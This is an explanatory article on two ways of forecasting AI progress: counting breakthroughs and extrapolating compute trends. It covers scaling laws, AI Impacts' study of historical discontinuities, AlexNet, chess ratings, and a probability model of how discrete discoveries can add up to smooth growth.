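# Forecasting AI Progress by Counting Breakthroughs or by Extrapolating Trends

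## What are the two ways of forecasting AI progress?

Forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually try to predict when AI will reach a milestone. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human cognitive work. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, and forecasters who use a more demanding one will tend to give later dates.

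Forecasters use two main methods to predict when AI will reach a milestone. Some treat progress as a series of breakthroughs and ask how many are still needed. Others treat it as a trend, a quantity that grows at a roughly regular rate, and ask how much further it has to grow.

Two forecasters could look at the same models and the same history and predict different dates for AGI. One who counts breakthroughs might say that two discoveries are missing and that such discoveries come every few years, which puts AGI in the first half of the 2030s. One who extrapolates trends might say that AGI needs a thousand times more "effective compute" than today's models have, and that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, which puts AGI less than three years away. The twelvefold growth is a published estimate, but the two discoveries and the factor of a thousand are only illustrations.

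### Training compute, efficiency and effective compute

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer feeds it text, compares the model's guess about the next word with the real one, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Outside estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

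Forecasters care about this number because a model's error falls with training compute in a regular way. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that relationship. In its simplest form it reads:

error = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply error falls. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times more compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute.

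"Error" in this formula measures how badly the model predicts text, not how well it does on exams or whether it could hold a job. The link between prediction error and these abilities is empirical. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours (first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026), reports that each tenfold increase in training compute has historically brought a steady gain across many tests. Forecasts by trend rely on this looser regularity as much as on the scaling law itself.

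Researchers also find ways to do more with the same hardware. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 30 units of compute to reach some level and a new method needs 10, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 30 ÷ 10 = 3. A laboratory that runs the new method on 10 units gets the performance the old method would give on 30, so its effective compute is 30. If the laboratory also quadruples its hardware, it has 40 units, and its effective compute is 40 × 3 = 120, twelve times the 10 units it began with.

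These factors are close to the actual annual rates, according to figures from 80,000 Hours. Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better methods have made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. The efficiency figure is less certain because it depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

Two neural network designs come up repeatedly in arguments about efficiency. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, processes a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, with learned "gates" that control what it keeps and drops. Because each step depends on the one before, training an LSTM on very long texts is slow. The Transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, processes all the words of a passage at once and learns how much weight each word should give to every other. This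 suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, and the Transformer soon replaced the LSTM as the standard design for language models.

A forecaster who counts breakthroughs records the Transformer as one discovery, while a forecaster who extrapolates trends estimates how much compute it saved and includes that compute-equivalent gain as a multiplier in the trend. The gain is defined only if the old method could have reached the same performance with enough compute. If it couldn't, the improvement can't be placed on the trend curve. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about whether current methods could reach the abilities AI still lacks if they had enough compute.

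### Where the two habits came from

The first extrapolations used trends in computer hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs by comparing the retina with computer programs that did similar image processing, then scaling the result up to the whole brain. He extrapolated the falling price of computing to estimate the year when a machine of that power would be affordable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, made the same type of forecast around 2000.

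*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the researchers behind the AI 2027 scenario, reviews this history. Moravec first predicted 2010, but in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg each arrived at the late 2020s. These forecasters had estimated how much compute it takes to run something like a human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much it would take to *train* one. She also converted expected improvements in algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra compute, so her forecast used effective compute. Her median date was 2050. Later models have added the speed-up from AI doing part of the research, and the 2025 model starts from the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete.

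Its developers' best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, and that the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg hold up well beside those of their contemporaries. The record is thin, though. AGI had not arrived by 2010, and Moravec's own correction moved his date by thirty years.

The other approach, counting breakthroughs, is about as old as the field. John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, wrote in his introductory essay *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that human-level AI would require fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. On that view, hardware trends are almost no help in predicting AGI.

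Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made a more detailed case in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that running a poor algorithm on a faster machine only produces the wrong answer sooner. He named several advances that he believed were missing, including real understanding of language, learning that accumulates concepts over time, and the ability to plan at many levels of detail. Russell was wary of predicting when these advances would come, and explained why with an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

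Russell's example counts against confident forecasts of a late date as much as of an early one. If a missing idea can arrive overnight, a forecaster can infer little about timing from a list of missing ideas without also knowing how often such ideas arrive. McCarthy concluded that no date could be forecast, but the forecasters who count breakthroughs today estimate how often they arrive.

### Who leans which way now

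An essay from early 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, forecasts AGI by counting breakthroughs. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. The essay finds one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3, an OpenAI "reasoning model" trained to work through a problem before answering. That breakthrough was reinforcement learning (training by reward) on machine-generated chains of reasoning. The essay judges that AGI requires several more breakthroughs of that size, including the ability to keep learning after training, so reaching it from o3 should take at least twice as long as getting from GPT-4 to o3. This estimate is weak because its rate of progress is based on one breakthrough in a single interval. The essay also notes that factors such as bigger budgets and help from AI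 could raise the rate, while harder problems could lower it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecasts by extrapolating the trend, which does not require knowing what the next discovery will be. In January 2025 he expected "powerful capabilities" within two to three years. A year later he wrote, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that if the exponential continues, AI will overtake humans at practically every task within a few years at most. He granted that the continuation is "not certain" but pointed to a decade-long track record. He made the same case in an early 2026 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, where "end" means the point the curve is heading toward, not a stall in progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he gives the example of models going, within four years, from hardly managing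 a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. To a forecaster who counts breakthroughs, this is a claim that no more of them are needed.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, leans towards the view that progress depends on breakthroughs. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much larger computers. He argued that current models generalise far worse than people do, and estimated that a system that can learn as a human does was 5 to 20 years away.

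A forecaster can believe that AGI requires a new approach and still expect it soon. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of the idea that language models lead to AGI. Yet he has shortened his forecast, and 80,000 Hours quotes him as now expecting AGI in "several years".

One of LeCun's predictions also provides a small test of the counting method. In 2022 he said that no text could teach a language model, however powerful, that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months GPT-3.5 was answering questions about this correctly some of the time, and GPT-4 then did so easily. More training had produced an ability that supposedly needed a new idea, which shows that people who list the breakthroughs AI still needs can mistake a lack of training for a missing discovery. But this is a single example,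 chosen because LeCun was wrong, and answering a question about a table takes much less understanding of the physical world than a robot needs.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has forecast AGI in both years and breakthroughs. 80,000 Hours records that his estimate moved from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably 3–5 years" in January 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he told Bloomberg that one or two breakthroughs might still be needed, or perhaps a small handful, "less than five", according to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). He put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. He also disputed Sutskever's account of the field's history, saying that "we never left the age of research".

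In the other interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz 2026), Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", and named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context and long-term planning as the likely areas. He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough but that, if pushed, he would bet it was not. He rejected LeCun's view that large models are a dead end. He put a system with *all* the cognitive abilities of humans, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics, five to ten years away.

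By April 2026, Hassabis had softened his position. In Y Combinator's recorded interview *Demis Hassabis*, he said that at most one or two big ideas could be missing, put the odds that any were missing at about 50-50, and predicted AGI around 2030. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he again gave 2030, plus or minus a year. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Kanchwala also notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts.

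His predicted dates did not move steadily in one direction, and the January 2026 range was later than the one he had given a year before. His count of missing breakthroughs also varied, from "one or two" to "less than five" within days. Few people are better placed to know what is missing, so the variation suggests that the counting is hard. He told the Stanford audience that the one scientific surprise of the past fifteen years had been how well Transformers worked for language. Google had invented the Transformer and owned DeepMind at the time, but even there the importance of the discovery became clear only afterwards.

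All of these executives have money and reputation at stake, and the 80,000 Hours article considers them too optimistic. They also define the goal differently, so Amodei's "few years" and Hassabis's "two to three years" forecast different things.

### Combining the two

Few forecasters use one method alone. Hassabis says that Google DeepMind pursues both scaling and new ideas. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates first, then adjusts the result by judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, doubts most claims about the limits of current methods because so many have proved wrong in the past ten years, but he allows that continual learning and learning from little data may be real gaps. The 80,000 Hours article mostly extrapolates, but it also relies on discoveries. It notes that a new driver of progress has appeared every couple of years, and that reasoning models are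 the most important recent example. It also warns that investment and the research workforce cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. If their growth slows before AGI arrives, trend forecasts will have to predict slower progress, and more will depend on what researchers discover.

The dispute is about whether counting breakthroughs or extrapolating trends predicts AI progress better. The efficiency trend already includes the effects of discoveries made during the years it covers. If discoveries keep arriving at the same rate and have similar effects, a forecaster who extrapolates the trend and then adds several years for missing breakthroughs counts the same difficulty twice. But if the missing discoveries would give AI abilities that present methods couldn't produce with any amount of compute, efficiency could improve a thousandfold on schedule without AGI arriving.

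## What counts as a breakthrough, and how rare are they?

A forecaster who counts breakthroughs needs a rule for which discoveries to count. Researchers use at least five such rules, and a famous discovery such as the Transformer counts as a breakthrough under some but not others. The forecaster also needs to know how often breakthroughs happen. The largest attempt to measure this covered technologies from pyramids to chess programs, but it used only one of these rules.

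### Five definitions

The simplest rule is to list the important discoveries in a field, with dates, and keep those above a stated level of importance. The Median Group, a research organisation, built a forecasting model this way. It counts "insights", which *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what AI can do without using more resources. A list needs only names and dates, but it depends heavily on its compilers, who decide how important a discovery has to be and whether to enter it as one item or several. One compiler might enter only the Transformer, while another might also enter the earlier papers on weighing words against each other.

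Another rule compares a discovery with earlier progress. A discontinuity is a jump far beyond the earlier trend, and its size is how many years sooner it came than it would have at the earlier rate of progress. To measure one, a researcher has to choose a metric, such as the share of images that a program labels wrongly, and find enough years of data to show a trend. The researcher also has to decide what curve the earlier data follow and how large a jump must be to count.

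A forecaster can also set a minimum compute-equivalent gain for a breakthrough. Measuring this gain requires results for the old method at several levels of compute, to show how much more compute it would need to match the new one. The choice of minimum greatly affects the count. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. It estimated, without new experiments, that most of these techniques improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Raising the minimum from 5 to 20 would therefore reduce the share of these techniques that count as breakthroughs from most to only some.

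A stricter test is whether a new method has a larger scaling exponent than the old one, because then its compute-equivalent gain is bigger for large models than for small ones. To measure the exponents, researchers have to train both methods at many sizes and fit a curve to each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this and found exponents of 0.067 for an LSTM, 0.089 for an early Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. With these exponents, the modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM trained with compute C grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

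Someone still has to decide how large a change in the exponent counts as a breakthrough. The exponents for the early and modern Transformers differ by 0.004, which is more than the statistical uncertainty of the fits (at most 0.001). Gundlach and colleagues still treat the difference as negligible, which is reasonable because the settings of the training runs could easily shift the exponents by more than the fitting error. Their models were also small, with at most 29 million parameters, and several earlier studies had found that changing a model's design barely alters the exponent.

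Finally, a forecaster can count the arrival of an ability that AI did not have before. Russell and Hassabis have something like this in mind when they name what AI still lacks. Counting this way requires a test that earlier systems fail, plus evidence that they would have kept failing with more compute. That evidence is hard to get because nobody can train a model of unlimited size. LeCun's prediction about the object on the table was wrong on this point. The forecaster must also decide what success rate counts as having the ability. If the rate on some task goes from 1% to 10% to 60% over three generations of models, the date of arrival depends on the threshold chosen.

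### The AI Impacts investigation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent the years from 2015 to 2020 looking for discontinuities in the history of technology. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI was likely to make a sudden jump on the way to human-level ability, and they used past technologies as a baseline. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in April 2020, gives the method as seven steps:

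1. Collect examples of technologies that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin.
2. Choose specific metrics for each, such as the cotton one person can gin in a day, and find historical data.
3. Decide what shape the earlier progress had (usually a straight line or an exponential curve) and calculate its rate.
4. For each data point, work out how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents, and subtract the years that actually passed.
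5. Note every discontinuity of more than 10 years, and every one of more than 100.
6. Judge whether the new point clearly departs from the past trend.
7. Record anything interesting about the circumstances.

The group illustrates the fourth step with a made-up case. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, but it took 5, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

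The method subtracts the years that passed, so a long pause followed by a catch-up does not count as a discontinuity. In an example from AI Impacts (2019), a century passes without progress, then all the progress expected for that century arrives at once, and the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts calculated the earlier rate of progress from the first and last points of a stretch of data instead of fitting a line through all of them, which makes the result sensitive to those two points.

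The researchers called a discontinuity substantial if it was worth at least 10 years of progress. They classed substantial discontinuities as large if they were worth at least 100 years, and moderate otherwise. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity.

Many of these 88 discontinuities are weak evidence, because a new point can easily land far from the researcher's curve when the earlier data are sparse or irregular. A researcher therefore judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were large. Ten events produced the 14 large ones, since one event can cause jumps in several trends.

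*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece of the First World War), the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missiles, and a ceramic that superconducted at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a discontinuity of about 7,000 years.

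Nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed from discoveries in basic science, but some of the other jumps did not. By Grace's account, the Great Eastern was so large mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a very large ship would be a good idea. It lost money, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, possibly because no army had previously wanted to sacrifice accuracy and payload for range. A forecaster therefore can't treat a count of discontinuities as a count of discoveries, because some discontinuities come from a decision to spend money on an unusual goal.

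Some famous discoveries caused no discontinuity on the metrics that the group checked. Penicillin did not cause one in American deaths from syphilis. An effective treatment already existed, and penicillin's main advantage was being far less unpleasant to take. An ambiguous jump in the number of books followed the printing press, but it was no bigger than others in nearby centuries. The press had a clearer effect on the rate of growth, as the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

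Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a discontinuity should also expect faster progress afterwards, rather than extend the old slope from the new level.

The average trend had about a one in a thousand chance per year of producing a large robust discontinuity. On average, these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in trends that had at least one. Most progress therefore came from improvements that did not meet this standard, although some of those were still sizeable jumps.

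### How common are jumps in an ordinary technology?

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for discontinuities. They gathered around ninety suggestions from their own reading, online questions and a bounty for good examples, and they favoured technologies and metrics that seemed likely to show a jump. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as "a loose upper bound" on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends. The true frequency could still be higher, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

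The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which was not compiled with discontinuities in mind. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had developed discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

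Sempere's "big" was a looser standard than AI Impacts' "large and robust". He guessed that about a third of his 12 technologies would pass the stricter test, or about 4 out of 50 (8%). In AI Impacts' selected sample, 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had a large robust discontinuity. This rate is higher than Sempere's, as we would expect from the way the sample was selected.

AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, which allows a rough check on his guess. He had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts found large, robust discontinuities in three of those seven. If that rate is typical, about 5 of his 12 would pass, which is 10% of the list instead of 8%. Seven cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that his guess was not wildly off.

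Sempere's survey has its own biases. Wikipedia's editors are more likely to list a technology that changed history than one that improved quietly. He also judged whole technologies, while AI Impacts measured individual metrics, and a broad field such as aviation has many metrics that could jump. For technologies that have a big discontinuity at some point, he estimated about a 1% chance of one each year, based on an average wait of 88 years. He counted the wait from 1750 or from the technology's beginnings, whichever came later, and left out printing because its jump came three centuries before 1750.

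For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the probability of a large robust discontinuity from about 10% to 30%, partly because he thought OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 might have been one. He said he had not derived the adjustment in a principled way. Critics replied that GPT-3 followed a scaling law that its developers already knew, so any jump would have come from spending more on compute. Sempere's survey is more useful as a rough base rate for technology than as a forecast for AI.

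### Testing the verdict on AlexNet

AI Impacts included two trends from AI itself. One was image recognition, where many researchers would expect to find a discontinuity in 2012. That year a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a neural network trained on labelled images, in the annual ImageNet competition. Programs had to identify the objects in photographs and could give five answers for each image. The winning programs had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet's was 16.4%, while the best 2012 entry from another team had an error rate of 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a review of the competition, calls 2012 a "turning point". The vast majority of the next year's entries used the same type of network.

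AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken 9.4 ÷ 2.4 = 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead of the trend. A straight line is a poor model for an error rate, because cutting it from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. AI Impacts therefore also used the logarithm of the error, which gives 4 years, and its reciprocal (1 divided by the error), which gives 6.

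All three results depend on the 2.4-point improvement between 2010 and 2011. Two data points are too few to determine the shape of a curve, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier trend is "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error rate had been just 1.4 points higher, the verdict would reverse on two of the three measures. At 27.2% instead of 25.8%, the earlier rate of improvement would be 1 point a year, and AlexNet's lead would grow to 9.8 years on the raw error rate, 13 years on the logarithm and almost 18 on the reciprocal.

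Such a difference is plausible. The best conventional program of 2012 did slightly worse than the best of 2011, and the organisers changed some of the image categories between years, so the error rates are not strictly comparable. Estimating the older methods' rate of improvement from the conventional entries of 2010 and 2012 again gives 1 point a year. AlexNet was 9.8 points ahead of the best conventional program in 2012, or about ten years ahead at that rate.

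A longer record from another image test favours AI Impacts. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield et al., 2014) traced scores on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of about 10,000 photographs. A leading method scored 54.5% in 2008 and a better one scored 61.7% in 2010, a rise of 3.6 points a year. Networks similar to AlexNet reached 73.4% in late 2013. At the earlier rate, the extra 11.7 points would have taken a little over three years, which is about how long they took, so the new method's score was roughly on trend. The best score then rose to 82.4% in 2014, which is at most two or three years ahead of the trend. This series is short and has no scores from around the time AlexNet appeared, but it makes a jump equal to several decades of progress very unlikely.

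Chatfield and colleagues also found that part of the networks' advantage came from a technique that could be used with older methods. Neural network researchers routinely added cropped and mirrored copies of each image. When Chatfield and colleagues did the same for a conventional method, its score improved by about 3 points. The networks still led by around 10 points, so most of the advantage came from the new approach, but a forecaster who credits the whole gap to one discovery will slightly overstate that discovery's effect.

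The jump might look larger on the related task of locating objects within images. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) applied a network of this type to that task and reports that progress had been slow from 2010 to 2012. When the earlier trend is slower, a given improvement equals more years of progress at that rate.

The evidence therefore suggests that AlexNet was several years ahead of the earlier trend, possibly about ten on some measures, but nowhere near a hundred. Its effect on the rate of progress may have been more important. The winning error rate on ImageNet fell by about 9% from 2010 to 2011, but by 29% from 2012 to 2013 and by almost half the following year.

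### Chess ratings

The other AI trend was chess, for which the data are much better. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against each other in thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no discontinuity of ten years or more in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. The largest departure from the trend was a four-year jump in 2008, which stands out only because the rest of the series is so regular. The association switched some programs to faster computers at about the time that a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared, so it is hard to separate how much each contributed to the jump.

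The ratings cover programs on standard hardware, so they leave out Deep Blue, the purpose-built IBM machine that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Many people saw that match as the breakthrough in computer chess, but someone following the ratings would have seen computers improve steadily for years and would have expected them to pass the best human eventually.

Grace points out that two trends are too few to establish that AI progresses smoothly. The data for both trends also end before most of the progress in large language models.

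### The choice of metric and curve

The AlexNet calculation shows that the size of a discontinuity depends on the metric and the curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* provides a more extreme example, using the largest warships of the British Royal Navy from 1637 to 1876. The record for cargo capacity contains eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if researchers assume that size grew linearly at first and exponentially from 1804, but none if they fit a hyperbola.

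A hyperbola of this kind curves upward ever more steeply until it reaches infinity at a definite date. The formula that fits the ships is:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and the predicted size becomes infinite in about 1869. A ship launched shortly before then can't be far ahead of the hyperbola, because the curve reaches every size within a few years. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, is 416 years ahead of the exponential curve but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, the most possible for a ship launched that year. *Discontinuous Progress*, an earlier study by Sempere, used length instead of capacity and arrived at about 40 years, the time it took for another ship to exceed the Great Eastern's 211 metres.

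A curve that predicted infinitely large ships fitted the data before 1858 well, so nobody could have rejected it from those data, even though it was bound to fail and did. A forecaster extrapolating AI progress has the same problem, because several curves may fit the past equally well, and the latest model may be a surprise under one but not another.

AI Impacts uses a robustness test to remove cases where the past trend is too unclear to support a verdict. The test discards 68 of the 88 discontinuities, which deals with much of the problem but not all of it. Robustness is one researcher's judgement, and the Great Eastern is on the list of ten robust events even though a well-fitting curve reduces its jump from 416 years to 11. Grace expects further checking might change one or two entries on that list and would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

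The results also give some support to the objection. In ten of the trends, the researchers sometimes judged the past data to be linear and sometimes exponential, and all ten had discontinuities. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any. Discontinuities were therefore more common where the curve was harder to choose, though a real jump can itself make a trend's shape hard to identify.

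Discontinuities were also more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. A score on one narrow AI benchmark is more like a product feature than like the overall usefulness of AI, so a jump on a benchmark is weaker evidence of a breakthrough than a jump in a broader measure.

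Measuring in years creates another difficulty for AI, because the faster a trend is rising, the larger an improvement has to be to put it ten years ahead. Explosives had improved so slowly that even a doubling in power would have been centuries ahead of the trend. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as the 80,000 Hours figures suggest, a ten-year jump has to multiply efficiency by 3^10, or about 59,000. An AI discovery could transform the field and still fall far short of that. The absence of ten-year discontinuities in AI is therefore weak evidence that the field has had no important discoveries, though it is better evidence that a forecaster following the trend would not have been wrong by ten years.

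### Would AGI arrive with a jump?

AI Impacts also considered whether AGI might be an exception. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews a series of arguments for a large discontinuity and finds none convincing, though it treats the question as open. It starts from the premise that such jumps are very rare in technology generally, based on about five examples confirmed before the group had finished its historical investigation. After the investigation, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, so the baseline should probably be somewhat higher.

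According to one argument, intelligence might depend on a single, fairly simple idea. Evolution produced human intelligence quickly, which suggests that it did not need many separate inventions. If researchers are missing just one idea, finding it could produce AGI almost at once. AI Impacts replies that few of the many simple things people have invented caused discontinuities. This reply is weaker because the group had not compared simple inventions with complicated ones.

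Another argument is that AGI might bring new abilities that are already powerful when they first appear. AI Impacts' measure excludes cases that start from nothing, because the first example of anything is infinitely far ahead of a trend that has always been at zero. The group gives the example of a brand of scooter, whose number in the world goes from zero to one on the first day of production. It answers the argument by saying that an important new ability would also show up in some broader metric that people already track, such as how well a company can turn resources into profit, and that jumps in such metrics are rare.

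Gradual improvement can cause one of these rare jumps without any sudden discovery, as it did with the first non-stop Atlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. AI could follow the same pattern if a system can't take over a job until it is good enough at every skill the job requires. AI Impacts expects this effect to be limited, because people can usually hand over parts of a job before a machine can do all of it.

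### Applying the definitions to three AI discoveries

The table applies the five definitions to AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models. For the Transformer, it uses the 7.2-fold compute-equivalent gain estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which is worth nearly two years of algorithmic progress but has a wide 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7. For reasoning models, it uses a tenfold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, worth about two years if efficiency triples annually. Compute-equivalent gain appears twice, with minimums of 5 and 20, because the choice of minimum changes the result.

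| Definition | AlexNet | Transformer | Reasoning models | Breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on a judged list | Yes: a "turning point" in the review of the ImageNet competition | Yes: the one scientific surprise of the past fifteen years, according to Hassabis | Yes in the 2025 essay on AGI indicators; no if Hassabis's one surprise is the whole list | 3, or 1 on Hassabis's view |
| Discontinuity of more than 10 years | No: 3 to 6 years, from very little data | No: nearly 2 years | No: about 2 years | 0 |
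| Compute-equivalent gain above 5 | No estimate | Yes: 7.2 | Yes: about 10 | 2 |
| Compute-equivalent gain above 20 | No estimate | No | No | 0 |
| Larger scaling exponent | No estimate | Yes: 0.089 against 0.067 for the LSTM, in small models | No estimate | 1 |
| Arrival of a missing ability | No: earlier programs also labelled images, with more errors | No: LSTMs also predicted text | Unclear: depends on whether ordinary models could do the same with more compute | 0 or 1 |

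## How can separate discoveries add up to a smooth curve?

If AI progress comes from separate discoveries, a graph of it should look like a staircase, and a staircase with many small steps looks straight from a distance. The graphs that trend forecasters use look more like straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but this doesn't show that breakthroughs hardly matter. A smooth curve does give some information about the size of the steps, and a simple probability model shows how much.

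### A model of random gains

Suppose each discovery multiplies algorithmic efficiency by some factor. A 10% gain followed by a 20% gain multiplies it by 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32. Sums are easier to work with than products, so the model uses natural logarithms: ln 1.1 + ln 1.2 = ln 1.32. The logarithm of the total factor is the sum of the logarithms of the separate factors.

A compound Poisson process is a sum of this kind in which both the number of terms and their sizes are random. Discoveries arrive independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per year. The number that arrive in T years, N, follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are both λT. Each discovery adds a log gain X, with mean m and variance s². The total is:

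L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

With N discoveries, the expected total is N × m. Since N is λT on average:

mean of L = λT × m

The variance has two parts. The differing sizes of the gains contribute N × s², or λT × s² on average. The number of discoveries also varies, with variance λT, and each extra discovery shifts the total by about m, which contributes λT × m². Together:

variance of L = λT × (s² + m²)

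A curve looks smooth if its typical deviation is small compared with its total growth. The relative scatter measures this by dividing the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean:

relative scatter = √(1 + s²/m²) / √(λT)

If all gains are the same size, s is zero and the relative scatter is 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of discoveries, so quadrupling that number halves the relative scatter.

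### The same growth from small gains or large ones

Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year on average (as a geometric mean), which is 3^5 = 243-fold over five years. Twenty small gains a year could produce this growth if each added (ln 3)/20 = 0.055 to the logarithm of efficiency, an improvement of about 5.6%. A single 243-fold gain every five years could also produce it.

| Average rate | Size of each gain | Expected number in five years | Relative scatter | Chance of none in five years |
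|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a year | 5.6% | 100 | 10% | practically zero |
| 1 a year | 3-fold | 5 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 1 every five years | 243-fold | 1 | 100% | 37% |

With twenty gains a year, a scatter of 10% over five years equals half a year of growth, so a forecaster who extrapolates the trend will rarely be wrong by more than a year. The total gain will be between 140-fold and 421-fold about two-thirds of the time.

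With one discovery every five years on average, the same forecaster will usually be badly wrong. There is a 37% chance of no discoveries and no improvement in efficiency, a 37% chance of one discovery and a 243-fold improvement, and a 26% chance of two or more discoveries and an improvement of at least 59,000-fold.

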